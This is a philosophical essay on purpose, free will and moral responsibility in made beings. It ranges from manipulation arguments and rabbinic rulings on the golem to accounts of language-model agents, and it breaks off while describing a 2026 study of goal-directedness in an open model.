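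List's argument connects free will with intentional action, not with simpler behaviour that merely adjusts to reach an outcome. A thermostat counts as purposive on several accounts of purpose, but List denies that it has free will because he denies that it chooses.

### Ernie and Professor Plum

A made being might meet all of List's conditions and still seem unfree because somebody designed it to do what it does. The philosopher Alfred Mele gave this thought its best-known form in 2006. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen thirty years from now. She assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, atom by atom in a woman called Mary. Diana has calculated that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will think the matter over rationally in thirty years and then bring about the event. After that first moment she never interferes. The argument is:

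1. Because of how his zygote came about, Ernie does not act freely.
2. There is no relevant difference between Ernie and someone who grows from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely.

Mele is agnostic about compatibilism. A compatibilist can argue against the first premise by imagining that the same atoms came together by accident in another deterministic universe and formed a man who lived the same life. If this second man is free, it is hard to see why Ernie isn't, since they weigh the same considerations and neither could find any difference by examining himself. Someone who thinks Diana's plan does affect whether Ernie is free will deny the second premise instead.

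Either way, the argument doesn't support the claim that Ernie has no purposes. He deliberates, decides and acts on his decision, and the story would not be persuasive if he didn't. Diana also knows far more than most makers do. She foresaw and intended the event, while the woman who made the clay servant didn't expect the flood. If Diana's kind of planning is what takes away freedom, the servant's unplanned acts might still be free.

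Derk Pereboom's argument uses four cases in which Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White for selfish reasons. In all four, Plum meets the conditions that various compatibilists have offered for freedom. He acts from his own character, he endorses the desire he acts on, he responds to reasons, and he can understand moral reasons and control himself by them. The cases differ in what determines his decision:

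1. Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to ensure that he will choose murder.
2. Neuroscientists created him and programmed him from the start to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. Strict training at home and in his community made him reason that way.
4. He is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not free or responsible in the first case. He finds no difference between any case and the next that could explain why Plum would become free, so he concludes that Plum isn't free in the fourth case either. An artificial being's situation is like Plum's in the second case.

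Michael McKenna divides compatibilist replies into "hard-line" and "soft-line". A hard-line compatibilist says that Plum is free and responsible even when the neuroscientists press the button, because he meets all the conditions. A soft-line compatibilist agrees that Plum is unfree in at least the first case and looks for a difference that Pereboom missed.

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, takes the soft line and argues that Plum does not even decide in the first case. He compares Plum with a man in an example by Christopher Peacocke. A neurophysiologist reads the man's intentions and then produces the nerve signals for the matching movements. The man's arm goes up, as he intended, but only because someone else decided to raise it. Buckareff thinks the neuroscientists take over Plum's deliberation in a similar way. In his view,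 intentional action must start with an intention that the agent forms in response to reasons, and the agent must guide what follows. An ordinary deterministic process can meet both conditions.

The button may not prevent Plum from making a decision. If a drug made someone more selfish for an hour, and he then weighed the advantages of a murder and committed it, most people would say he decided to do it. Buckareff answers that a drug has no intentions, while the neuroscientists intend a particular outcome and guarantee it. This makes Plum's case more like a hijacking, but his reasoning may go through the same steps as that of the person who was drugged.

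Buckareff's argument concerns only direct manipulation. If he is right, a rabbi who sends a golem for water and steers its every step by reciting letters is the one who fetches the water. A rabbi who makes a golem, gives it an order and goes to bed is not guiding its steps in this way. Being designed therefore doesn't by itself stop a golem from meeting Buckareff's conditions, though its design might leave it without intentions.

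Buckareff says that an implanted device could take away a person's agency if it carried out its designer's intentions. A prosthesis that replaces damaged brain tissue does not do this, because it helps the person make up his own mind. A clay servant is harder to classify, because its maker chose every part of it. We would need to know which parts work together to pursue the servant's aims and which are there to overrule them, and knowing who put them in wouldn't be enough to tell us.

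Pereboom says that Plum would still not be responsible if a machine that had come into being by accident manipulated him in the same way, because the causes of his decision would still be beyond his control. On that view, the clay servant is no less free than an identical figure formed by a landslide, and no less free than the woman who gave the order if her world is deterministic too. Someone who thinks design, unlike an ordinary childhood, takes away freedom needs one of the soft-line differences to apply to design as well as to direct control.

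### Purpose without open alternatives

One can also hold that acting for a purpose requires no free will in any sense. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, define a fairly demanding kind of agent without mentioning free will. It must be able to build a model of the world, use the model to work out what different actions would lead to, and reliably perform the one with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action *i* is

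E_i = Σ_j p_ij U_ij

where *p_ij* is the probability that the action will lead to outcome *j*, and *U_ij* is how much the agent values that outcome.

In one example, someone is deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus. She values exercise at +5 and getting wet at −10, and there is a 0.8 chance of rain. Walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3. If the bus has a higher expected utility, she should take it.

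To make this calculation, she has to represent both walking and taking the bus, but both need not have been possible given the entire state of the world that morning. Adlam and colleagues allow the selection of an action to be deterministic or partly random, but not entirely random, since an agent whose choices bore no relation to its goals would not be pursuing them. For most of their argument, they even assume that the agent lives in a deterministic universe. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) similarly defines agency, whether natural or artificial, by the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways.

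This offers a way to accept much of List's point about explanation without his conclusion about free will. To explain why the chess program didn't castle, we have to mention castling, but we can say that the program represented castling as a move, gave it a low score and chose a different one. That explanation works even if the program was never going to castle. List could reply that by having an option he only means being able to represent it, evaluate it and carry it out. The remaining disagreement would then be mostly about whether to call this free will.

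Simpler purposive behaviour doesn't even require a system to represent its options. A torpedo turns when its target ship turns, and would have turned the other way if the ship had. Its behaviour is purposive because its course depends on where the ship is. That dependence is compatible with determinism, and a torpedo whose rudder sometimes moved by chance would be worse at reaching its target.

Steward would say that the torpedo doesn't act, and by her definition it doesn't. But its movements are still directed at the ship and adjust to reach it. The same is true of a servant that cannot choose to stop fetching water, or an angel that cannot disobey and still finds its way to Sodom. If the servant meets a locked gate and takes another route, we can explain the detour by where it was heading, without knowing whether it could have chosen not to go.

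## Responsibility: the golem in Jewish law and the debate over artificial moral agents

Suppose the clay servant floods the neighbour's cellar while pursuing a purpose, but feels nothing and cannot choose to stop. The neighbour will still want to know who is to blame and who will pay. Rabbis have treated the golem as a legal problem for about three hundred years, and have dealt with people whom no court may punish for their acts for far longer. More recently, philosophers have argued over whether a machine could be a moral agent, answerable for what it does.

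### A golem in the prayer quorum

Certain Jewish prayers require a minyan, a quorum of ten. Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025) credits Tzvi Ashkenazi, known as Hakham Tzvi, with bringing the golem into Jewish law in 1712, when he asked whether one could count toward the quorum. His grandfather, Elijah of Chelm, had supposedly made a golem.

Hakham Tzvi's answer, responsum 93, is on Sefaria with a translation. He first gives a reason to leave the golem out. The Bible speaks of God being sanctified among "the children of Israel", and a golem has no parents. But the Talmud says that Scripture treats anyone who raises an orphan as the child's parent. For example, the Bible mentions five sons of Michal, although Merav bore them and Michal only raised them. Hakham Tzvi adds that the handiwork of the righteous is their offspring, so a golem with a righteous maker might be a child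 of Israel.

Hakham Tzvi rules that a golem cannot count toward a minyan because Zeira destroyed the silent man Rava had made. If the man could have completed a minyan, he would have been useful, and Zeira would not have destroyed him. According to Jewish Journal, his argument is that Zeira was not a murderer, so the man was never fully human. In the responsum, however, Hakham Tzvi says that Zeira would have spared a useful man even though killing him was not bloodshed. He never asks whether a golem could understand the prayers or mean them.

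An argument from usefulness is easy to reject, because Zeira may have had another reason to destroy the man. *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature* (Bleich, 1998) describes a reply by Zadok ha-Kohen of Lublin, who said the whole argument had come to him in a dream. Zadok thought golems keep growing, as the one in Chelm did, and that Zeira feared the damage a larger one would do. If so, we can't infer from the man's destruction whether he could have joined the ten.

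Hakham Tzvi's son, Jacob Emden, thought his father need not have asked. According to *A Made Man* (Biberfeld, 2020), Emden argues in responsum 2:82 that a golem cannot rank above a deaf-mute, an insane person or a minor, none of whom counts toward a minyan even though all three are human. Bleich adds that Emden thought a golem able to hear and understand words should also be able to speak, so Rava's man must have been deaf as well as mute. Emden's inference is doubtful, since a dog can learn what "sit" means without being able to say it. It also undermines his father's proof, because if Rava's man was unfit only because he was deaf, a golem that could hear and talk might still qualify.

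Zadok disagreed with Emden about deaf-mutes too. In his view, they lack legal capacity only because they cannot communicate and so cannot develop their minds. A golem comes into the world as a grown man, so it may have full powers of reason even if it never speaks. Yet Zadok held that it has no soul, will get neither reward nor punishment in the afterlife, and is not bound by the commandments that Moses addressed to the children of Israel. So his golem is human and may be rational, but it is not answerable to God for what it does.

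Another nineteenth-century rabbi, Judah Asad, compared the golem with a man who falls asleep during prayers. The *Shulhan Arukh*, the standard code of Jewish law, lets the sleeper count toward the quorum of ten. A critic of that ruling objected that the soul leaves the body during sleep. Asad observed that anyone who accepted this objection would have to exclude a golem, because it has no soul, only an animating spirit. Hakham Tzvi must therefore have accepted the code's ruling, or he would have had no reason to ask whether a golem counts. If a sleeping man can complete the quorum, a person doesn't have to be aware of the prayers to count toward it.

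### Whether destroying one is murder

Hakham Tzvi's remark that killing Rava's man was not bloodshed rests on a verse in Genesis, usually translated "Whoever sheds the blood of man, by man shall his blood be shed." The Hebrew can also mean "whoever sheds the blood of a man *within* a man", and the Talmud uses this reading to forbid killing a fetus. Hakham Tzvi infers that the verse protects only those formed in a womb.

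Three objections seriously weaken the argument from the womb. Gershon Leiner, a later rabbi, replied that on this reasoning anyone could have killed Adam with impunity, which he thought absurd. Bleich adds that the Talmud's reading is probably meant to extend the ban to the fetus, not to exclude anyone else. The verse also belongs to the laws given to Noah, while the prohibition of murder for Jews comes from other verses.

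Abraham Azulai, an early seventeenth-century kabbalist, thought destroying a golem was permissible for the simpler reason that it has only the vitality of an animal. Emden ends his responsum by agreeing that it is "an animal in the form of man". Zadok thought a golem was human in every sense, and Bleich attributes to Leiner and the Maharsha the view that it would be human if it could speak. A fourth view is that it is not alive at all. In a later list reported by Jewish Vues, Bleich sorts the opinions a little differently: a golem is a Jew, a person but not a Jew, an animal, or an inanimate object.

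None of these arguments depends on whether the golem would suffer. Consciousness does matter in Navon's *AI Personhood*, which applies the rule that Jewish law takes the stricter course when someone might be breaking a biblical commandment. He argues that we must therefore treat a being as a full person if there is reasonable doubt about whether it has human-level consciousness. This would give us duties toward the being without making it responsible for anything, just as we have duties toward a newborn baby who has none toward us.

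Gil Student, a rabbi who edits a website on Jewish thought, doubts that much of this is rigorous law. In *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (Jewish Link, 2025), he says it is obvious that a golem cannot join a minyan. He objects that Hakham Tzvi's evidence comes from the non-legal parts of rabbinic literature, which nobody has to take literally. Rabbis have also asked whether a golem's corpse would be ritually impure, and whether a golem could keep a lost object it found or would have to give it to its maker.

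Student seems right about the proofs, since Hakham Tzvi draws a rule of law from a story a few lines long in which Zeira never explains himself. But Student thinks the discussion is valuable, because we may soon live among beings that fit none of the law's categories. He cites a claim by Isaiah Horowitz, a seventeenth-century rabbi, that Joseph's brothers did nothing wrong when they ate from live animals and misbehaved with girls, because they had created the animals and the girls by kabbalah. Student says that generalising this would make it perfectly moral to assault a lifelike robot, which he finds hard to accept.

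He looks for a better principle in the work of Nissim Gaon, an eleventh-century rabbi in Tunisia, who held that some laws are so intuitive that they bind people without a command. Perhaps the prohibitions of murder and theft likewise bind a golem that can reason. Its duties would then depend on its ability to reason, not on its parentage or the kind of soul it had.

### Deed without thought

Rabbinic law commonly groups the deaf-mute, the insane person and the minor together. According to Jacob's *Insanity in Criminal Cases* (1987), no court may punish them for their offences, and their legal liability is limited. Their actions can still change the legal status of things.

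The classic statement is in the Mishnah, the legal collection of around 200 CE on which the Talmud comments. Mishnah Tohorot 8:6 concerns a young pigeon that has fallen into a winepress. If a competent adult merely intends to take it out for a person to eat, the pigeon legally becomes food and can therefore become ritually impure. If a deaf-mute, an insane person or a minor forms the same intention, nothing changes. But if one of them takes the pigeon out for a person to eat, it becomes food, because such people "have deed but not thought".

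Under this rule, a child's intention has no legal force on its own, even though a hungry seven-year-old may fully intend to eat the pigeon. The Talmud discusses a harder case in Hullin 12b–13a, where the child's action reveals his thought. Priests had to slaughter burnt offerings on the north side of the Temple courtyard. If a boy leads an animal from the south side to the north and slaughters it there, he appears to know what he is doing. The Talmud concludes that a thought revealed this way counts under rabbinic law but not under biblical law.

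The boy's walk across the courtyard shows onlookers what he is trying to do, just as the clay servant's detour round the handcart does. The rabbis accept that evidence but limit what follows from it, so their law distinguishes having a purpose from having a legally competent intention.

Emden's comparison doesn't place a golem firmly in this group, since he says only that it cannot rank any higher. If it did belong there, its deeds would have the same force as a child's. Children who hollow out a nut to use as a measure turn it into a vessel, and a golem with a knife presumably would too. But if a golem is an animal, as Emden finally says, its acts may count for less. Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, an opinion that a committee of Conservative rabbis approved by eighteen votes to none, recalls a Talmudic case about an elephant. Someone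 who wants to walk farther than usual on the Sabbath can deposit food at a distance beforehand. If an elephant or a monkey carries the food there, the deposit is invalid unless a person receives it at the other end. Later rabbis called this sort of carrying "the act of a monkey" and treated it as mere transport. (Nevins also notes that his committee has since revised the status of deaf people, whom the ancient rule underestimated.)

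### Moral agents without minds

In 2004 the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a kind of moral agent that needs no mind. On their account, an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules for doing so. It is a *moral* agent if what it does can cause moral good or evil. One of their examples is a search-and-rescue dog. The dog thinks it is playing a game and is not responsible for anything, but it is a source of moral good because it saves someone's life.

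Their key premise is that we can identify the source of a good or evil act without deciding whether that source has beliefs, feelings or intentions. The clay servant responds to the handcart and sets off by itself, so it would qualify as a moral agent if it could also learn. The neighbour could then call it a bad one and demand that someone repair or unmake it. That is often what people need most after an accident, and they can do it without a theory of the servant's mind.

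The best reply is that this changes the meaning of "moral agent". Bacteria that become resistant to a drug respond to their surroundings, change without prompting and adapt, and they kill people, but nobody thinks they have done anything wrong. Floridi and Sanders can answer that they never said so, because they separate being the source of an evil from being responsible for it. In that case the neighbour can use their theory to trace where the water came from, but not to decide whom to blame. Semler says that defenders of such accounts still have to justify their looser criteria. Floridi and Sanders describe something closer to the Mishnah's deed without thought than to an agent that acts for moral reasons.

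### Whether a moral agent has to feel

Kenneth Himma keeps the ordinary concept of moral agency and argues that a machine could satisfy it only by being conscious. According to Semler, the key premise of Himma's 2009 argument is that deliberation and understanding require consciousness.

Semler replies by breaking understanding into abilities, using a list by the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose someone tells a cleverer clay servant that it was wrong to flood the cellar because the water ruined the neighbour's winter food. The servant understands this, on Hills's account, if it can do such things as:

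- follow the explanation and restate it in its own words
- draw the conclusion from the reason, and supply the reason when it hears only the conclusion
- do the same in similar cases, for instance by working out that it shouldn't let the goat into the neighbour's pantry either.

None of these abilities includes a feeling. Himma could insist that a being might have them all and still grasp nothing, but he would then have to say what grasping consists of and why responsibility needs it. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa points out that people sometimes know that an act is wrong without being able to explain why, so a test of explanation might exclude an inarticulate person who understands. That objection doesn't help Himma, because it suggests that the list demands too much, and he needs to show that it demands too little.

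Carissa Véliz (2021) calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that they cannot respond to moral reasons because they are not sentient. She says that when we think about doing something, we imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this moves us. We don't need to have felt every kind of pain to do this, but we need some sense of what pain is. Her key premise is that a being without any such sense cannot care about others, and that without caring it cannot act for moral reasons.

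Semler thinks that responding to moral reasons takes three abilities. In her example, a man called Aleks can get home faster by a path on which he would injure a bystander. He has to notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against the fast path, and let that reason change his route. Sympathy may help him notice, but he could also recognise pain from a description or from signs of it in the nervous system. Semler admits that emotions often help humans make moral decisions faster and more accurately. They can also mislead us, as when fear makes a soldier shoot too soon.

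A being that has never felt pain would have an incomplete concept of it. It could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Raffaele Rodogno argues that this isn't enough, and compares moral concepts with colour. A blind woman whose device detects light frequencies could sort objects by colour, but he thinks she would miss connections that depend on how colours look, such as their links to moods. Semler answers that the woman can learn that blue calms people, and can guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. It would be odd to say that she lacks the concept of red altogether.

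Semler also disputes the link between having some experience and understanding other people's. Mel has been sad, but that doesn't tell her what depression is like, and a depressed friend could fairly object if she claimed it did. We also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we cannot imagine being one. These examples show that a little experience isn't enough for understanding, but Véliz claims only that it is necessary. Mel might still need to have felt sadness to understand depression. Semler concedes that her view is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

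Psychopaths look like better evidence for Véliz. They are often good at working out what others feel but don't share the feeling, and Elisa Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires sharing it. Semler suggests instead that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that they may fail to be moral agents because they are poor at governing themselves rationally. We blame psychopaths for what they do, which would be hard to explain if we didn't think at least some of them were responsible.

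Véliz's strongest point is that the badness of pain seems to lie in how it feels, so a zombie, which feels nothing, has to rely on others for the most basic reason not to hurt people. But suppose a piano tuner has gone tone-deaf and uses an electronic meter, with no idea what is unpleasant about a flat note. If the meter shows that a note is flat and he leaves it that way so he can go to lunch, the customer can rightly complain, and being unable to hear the problem would be a poor excuse. Likewise, never having felt pain seems a poor excuse for causing it when one knew that it was wrong.

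The tuner cares about some things, such as lunch. Véliz could argue that a zombie cares about nothing, so a meter reading would never lead it to act. Semler replies that a zombie could want others to be well off, and might even be less selfish than we are, since it would take no pleasure in getting its own way. Whether a zombie could want others' well-being for its own sake depends on whether such a desire requires feeling, which nobody has settled. If it does, Véliz is right that a zombie cannot act for moral reasons, but her appeal to pain alone does not show this.

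Blame raises a further difficulty because much of what we do to wrongdoers assumes that they can feel it. Semler gives the example of a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, explains why, and offers to compensate the victim. It will never feel guilty, and prison would not make it miserable. Semler accepts that some practices would be pointless here, such as praise meant to make someone happy, and that theories which put emotion at the centre of responsibility will exclude the zombie. Even so, the victim can ask it for an explanation and for money. A being without feeling could be responsible in the sense of answering for what it did and putting it right, but not in the sense of deserving to suffer. Anyone who thinks blame also requires free will must add that condition to both senses.

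### Who answers for the flood

The clay servant with the bucket is not a moral agent in Semler's sense, so the obvious person to hold responsible is the woman who gave the order. But she didn't flood the cellar herself, so holding her responsible requires some principle that connects her to what her servant did.

Rabbinic law has a general rule that a person's agent is like the person, so someone can send an agent to arrange a marriage. The rule doesn't apply to wrongdoing. In Nevins's example, if one man tells another to fetch an ox from a neighbour's barn, and the second man steals it, the thief is liable and cannot plead that he was following orders, because God had already told him not to steal. But the man who sent him is still morally at fault, and the medieval philosopher and jurist Maimonides calls someone who encourages another's wrongdoing in this way a partner in the sin.

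Two rabbis in the Talmud limit this exception. Ravina says it applies only to an agent who is himself bound by the law, and Rav Sama says it applies only to an agent who can choose whether to do the deed. They are discussing a courtyard, which can acquire property for its owner when something lands in it. A courtyard is not bound by the law and cannot choose, so the owner is liable if it "steals" a goat. The clay servant also fails both tests, so the woman is liable for the flood. Nevins reaches the same conclusion about the machines of 2019, and says that whipping a self-driving car for killing a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing the courtyard.

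One objection to Ravina's test concerns wives and slaves, who could not pay the fine for theft because they did not control any property. The answer is that they were still forbidden to steal, and had to pay once they were divorced or freed. So a being might be responsible for damage even if it owned nothing to pay for it. If a golem with no property damaged a neighbour's cellar, the neighbour would have to pay for the repairs even if he won his case.

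The law can also leave a loss with the victim when the agent isn't responsible. In an early rabbinic commentary on Exodus, a man whose sheep graze in someone else's field is exempt if he had handed them to a competent person, but he has to pay if he had handed them to a deaf-mute, an insane person or a minor. A later commentator whom Nevins quotes explains that giving sheep to such a keeper amounts to leaving them unguarded. On this explanation the man pays for his own carelessness, and nobody has to decide what the keeper intended. Under the Mishnah, however, someone who sends a fire with any of these three is exempt in a human court and liable only before heaven, so the victim can't make him pay.

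Blame is harder to assign when the maker and the user are different people. Suppose the woman bought her servant from a potter. Nevins thinks liability should fall on whoever is most responsible for the particular act, whether designer, manufacturer, seller or user, and that the law needs a way for them to share it. He also discusses an argument by Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka that could free the user from liability. The medieval commentator Nahmanides distinguished an ox under the yoke, which is like a tool in a craftsman's hand, from a donkey that walks by itself with a little encouragement. Sprung and Malka suggest that a self-driving car is more like the donkey, because it chooses when to stop, turn and change route.

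If this is right, a user has less control over a servant the better it manages without supervision, and a servant can become independent in this way long before it can understand a moral reason. Then neither the user nor the servant would be responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. But Nahmanides was explaining who breaks the Sabbath when an animal works, and applying his distinction to a flooded cellar requires a further argument. Sending out something that one can't control may itself be careless.

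Makers who claim ownership of what their creations invent also find it difficult to deny responsibility for the damage those creations cause. *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks* describes a case in which officials had to decide whether to grant a patent to a robot. Michael Vigoda, an expert on Jewish law, advised that whatever an AI purports to invent belongs to its creator, and the application failed.

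In the story, the woman gave an open-ended order to a servant that couldn't tell when the barrel was full, and she wasn't there to stop it. She didn't mean to flood anything, but she was careless and ought to pay. If the potter knew about the defect and kept quiet, he should pay part of it. If neither of them could have known about the defect, nobody is to blame, although a court could still decide that the person who profits from the servant should bear the cost. If the servant had understood what the water was doing to the neighbour's food, and could have put down the bucket, it would share the blame.

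## Whether current AI systems act for purposes

Philosophers disagree about whether systems built on language models act for purposes, because they use different accounts of agency and because the numbers inside a model are hard to interpret. Engineers can read every one of those numbers and know how it got there, but this hasn't settled the question.

### From predicting words to running errands

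A language model learns by predicting text. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, illustrate the process with the words "Elephants don't play":

1. Engineers start with a network of random numbers, called parameters, and feed it the words.
2. The network gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. At first it might favour "purple".
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually comes next in the source text, "chess", and calculates the error.
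4. It adjusts each parameter slightly to make the error smaller, then moves on to another piece of text.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion words and word fragments. Engineers then train such a model on examples of particular tasks and on people's ratings of its answers. Many newer models also get rewards for good reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. Training on ratings and rewards is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something and then changes to make whatever earned a reward more likely. The parameters stay fixed after training ends.

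By itself, the finished model only continues the text it is given. It keeps no record of a conversation, so other software has to feed the earlier messages back in each time. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

An AI agent is a model run in a loop. When the woman asked her agent for the cheapest train to Prague, the model wrote a request to search the timetable. Other software ran the search and added the results to the model's input, and the model used them to write its next request. These steps repeat until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. Developers can also give the model a file for notes, have it write a plan and criticise its own work, or let it hand tasks to other agents.

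Without the loop, a model can write "book the 9.15" but receives no report that the train is full. With the loop, it receives that report and can try the 10.40. This is feedback in the sense of the 1943 paper on purpose. Chai and Railton note that people often can't specify every step in advance. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to dictate each turn, so the passenger supplies the destination and the system works out the route. Likewise, the woman gave the agent its goal but never told it to check the 10.40.

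A user can correct a mistake in a chat, but a mistake in an agent's loop can spoil every later step. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has about an even chance of getting through 35 steps without a mistake. On long tasks it therefore has to notice and recover from its errors, as the clay servant did when it met the handcart.

### Minimal agents or talking libraries

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning can be minimal agents, because they learn from the results of what they do. Some also use a model of their surroundings to predict the result of each option, and Butlin thinks we can reasonably say that these systems act for reasons. His argument applies only partly to language models, because most of their training consists of predicting text and only the later stages resemble the training he describes.

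Like the rat that learned to press a lever for food, a language model may write working code partly because working code was rewarded in training. But the rat already wanted the food, and we have no similar reason to think that the model wanted its reward, which is a number the training program uses to adjust the model's parameters.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, including those trained by reinforcement learning. They say these systems only optimise objectives that someone else set, whereas a bacterium adjusts to its surroundings in order to survive. But the bacterium didn't choose its goal of survival either, and it can't give that goal up.

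Formosa and colleagues also compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and never learned to question the values that others imposed on them. Such people may lack full autonomy, but they still act. A woman whose family raised her to serve her brothers cooks their dinner on purpose. The comparison therefore supports the paper's claims about autonomy better than its claims about basic agency. Their case doesn't depend on consciousness, since they accept that bacteria behave purposefully without awareness and allow that future artificial systems could be agents without feeling anything.

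Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran earlier proposed with Di Paolo and Rohde. They find that a language model fails the individuality condition because its own activity neither produces nor changes it. It fails the normativity condition because it generates no goals of its own, and it partly fails the asymmetry condition because it isn't the source of its exchanges with people. They conclude that it is a "library-that-talks" rather than an autonomous agent. It can carry out tasks that have a purpose built into their structure, though it has no purpose itself.

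They acknowledge that this verdict depends on their theory. They write that if having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, one can comfortably call language models agents.

Their verdict is most convincing for a model that doesn't run in a loop. An agent that keeps notes can change its later behaviour through what it writes today, and one that works unattended for days initiates much of its interaction with its surroundings. Such agents still don't fully meet the other two conditions, because they don't build or repair themselves and they get their goals from users. But the same is true of the homing torpedo, which adjusts its course to reach a ship. So one can accept that language-model agents aren't autonomous and still think that their behaviour is purposive.

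Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also resist treating large models primarily as agents, and instead see them as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated. This seems right when someone asks a chatbot how to prune a rose and gets the combined advice of many gardeners. It fits the booking agent less well, because the agent tries the 10.40 when the 9.15 is full, which a library containing the timetable cannot do.

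Luciano Floridi describes current AI systems as having "agency without intelligence". Barandiaran and Almendros explain that, on his view, an agent needs only the ability to do certain things and enough independence to do them without outside direction. "Intelligence" here has to mean something like understanding, since OpenAI reported in 2023 that its GPT-4 model matched people on many professional exams. Barandiaran and Almendros think Floridi's definition may be too broad. A railway company could use it to judge whether a system can sell tickets unattended, but it doesn't settle whether the system sells them for a reason.

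### Agency in the eyes of other people

Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents Without Agency* that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, especially when they hold someone accountable. They think all these philosophers are wrong to treat it as a property of an individual. They cite a study in which some people treated a chatbot as an agent and others didn't. They also draw on anthropology. In English, the boy is the subject both when he throws a rock and when he falls, but speakers of some languages have to mark the boy who throws differently from the boy who falls.

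Disagreement about which systems are agents doesn't make agency a matter of attribution, any more than disagreement about which mushrooms are poisonous makes toxicity one. Timaite and Castelle could reply that being an agent is more like being a suspect, which does depend on how others treat you. That may be true of being accountable, but the booking agent will try the 10.40 whether or not anyone is watching or has an opinion about it.

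They also warn that companies have an incentive to describe their products as agents, because this can move the blame from the company to the product. The warning is sensible, but heeding it doesn't require denying that the product has a purpose. A company can be responsible for what such a product does, just as the woman was responsible for the flooded cellar even though her servant found its own way to the well.

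In August 2026, Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, proposed sorting agents by whether their agency is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This gives eight types:

| | Human | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral | an adult (conventional) | an AI system as a moral agent (controversial) |
| Individual, legal | a legally competent adult (conventional) | an animal, or perhaps an AI system (controversial) |
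| Collective, moral | a nation held responsible for an atrocity (contested) | a company with moral duties (contested) |
| Collective, legal | a people liable for reparations (contested) | a company that signs contracts (conventional) |

Legal agency is the ability to change rights and duties through one's actions. A newborn baby has rights but cannot sell a house, so it is a legal person without much legal agency. Fourie thinks no AI technology is likely to have moral agency. He separates the two kinds of agency so that lawmakers can consider legal agency for AI systems without assuming that those systems are moral agents.

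The typology classifies the standing an agent might have, which is useful to a legislator, but it doesn't show whether an AI system acts for a purpose. A system could adjust its behaviour to reach a goal without having either kind of standing, just as a cat stalking a mouse has a purpose regardless of its legal status.

### Measuring how hard a model tries

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann think that whether language models have beliefs is an empirical question. Sceptics argue that a model can't have beliefs because its training only rewards it for predicting the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that keeping track of what is true might help it predict words, much as keeping track of the world helps animals survive and reproduce. They also tested two methods for reading beliefs from a model's internal states. Both methods failed in basic ways, for example when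 sentences contained "not", so Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim to have found any beliefs.

Goals are easier to test from the outside. A model may fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has, and an ordinary test score doesn't separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as

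GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R** is the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that it does everything it can toward the goal, and a score of 0 means that it might as well have acted at random.

In one task, the model is given three, four or five imaginary blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings vary randomly by about a tenth of the block's height, so it should measure several times and take the average. To find *R**, the researchers asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block. They then used its errors to simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. Suppose random choices give a tower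 of 15 centimetres, the simulated tower is 17, and the model's actual tower is 16. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

In the spring of 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each one thirty times on every task and subtask with each number of blocks. Most of the models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information, and every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. In another, it measured the two most promising blocks four times each and chose the right pair.

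The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them. In a separate test on one model, telling it to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

Low-scoring models that stop measuring early could be serving another goal, since developers may have trained them to keep their answers short. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Their formula also doesn't measure how sophisticated an agent is, so a thermostat that always does the little it can would score 1.

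### Looking for the goal inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text map of a grid and had it move one square at a time toward a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

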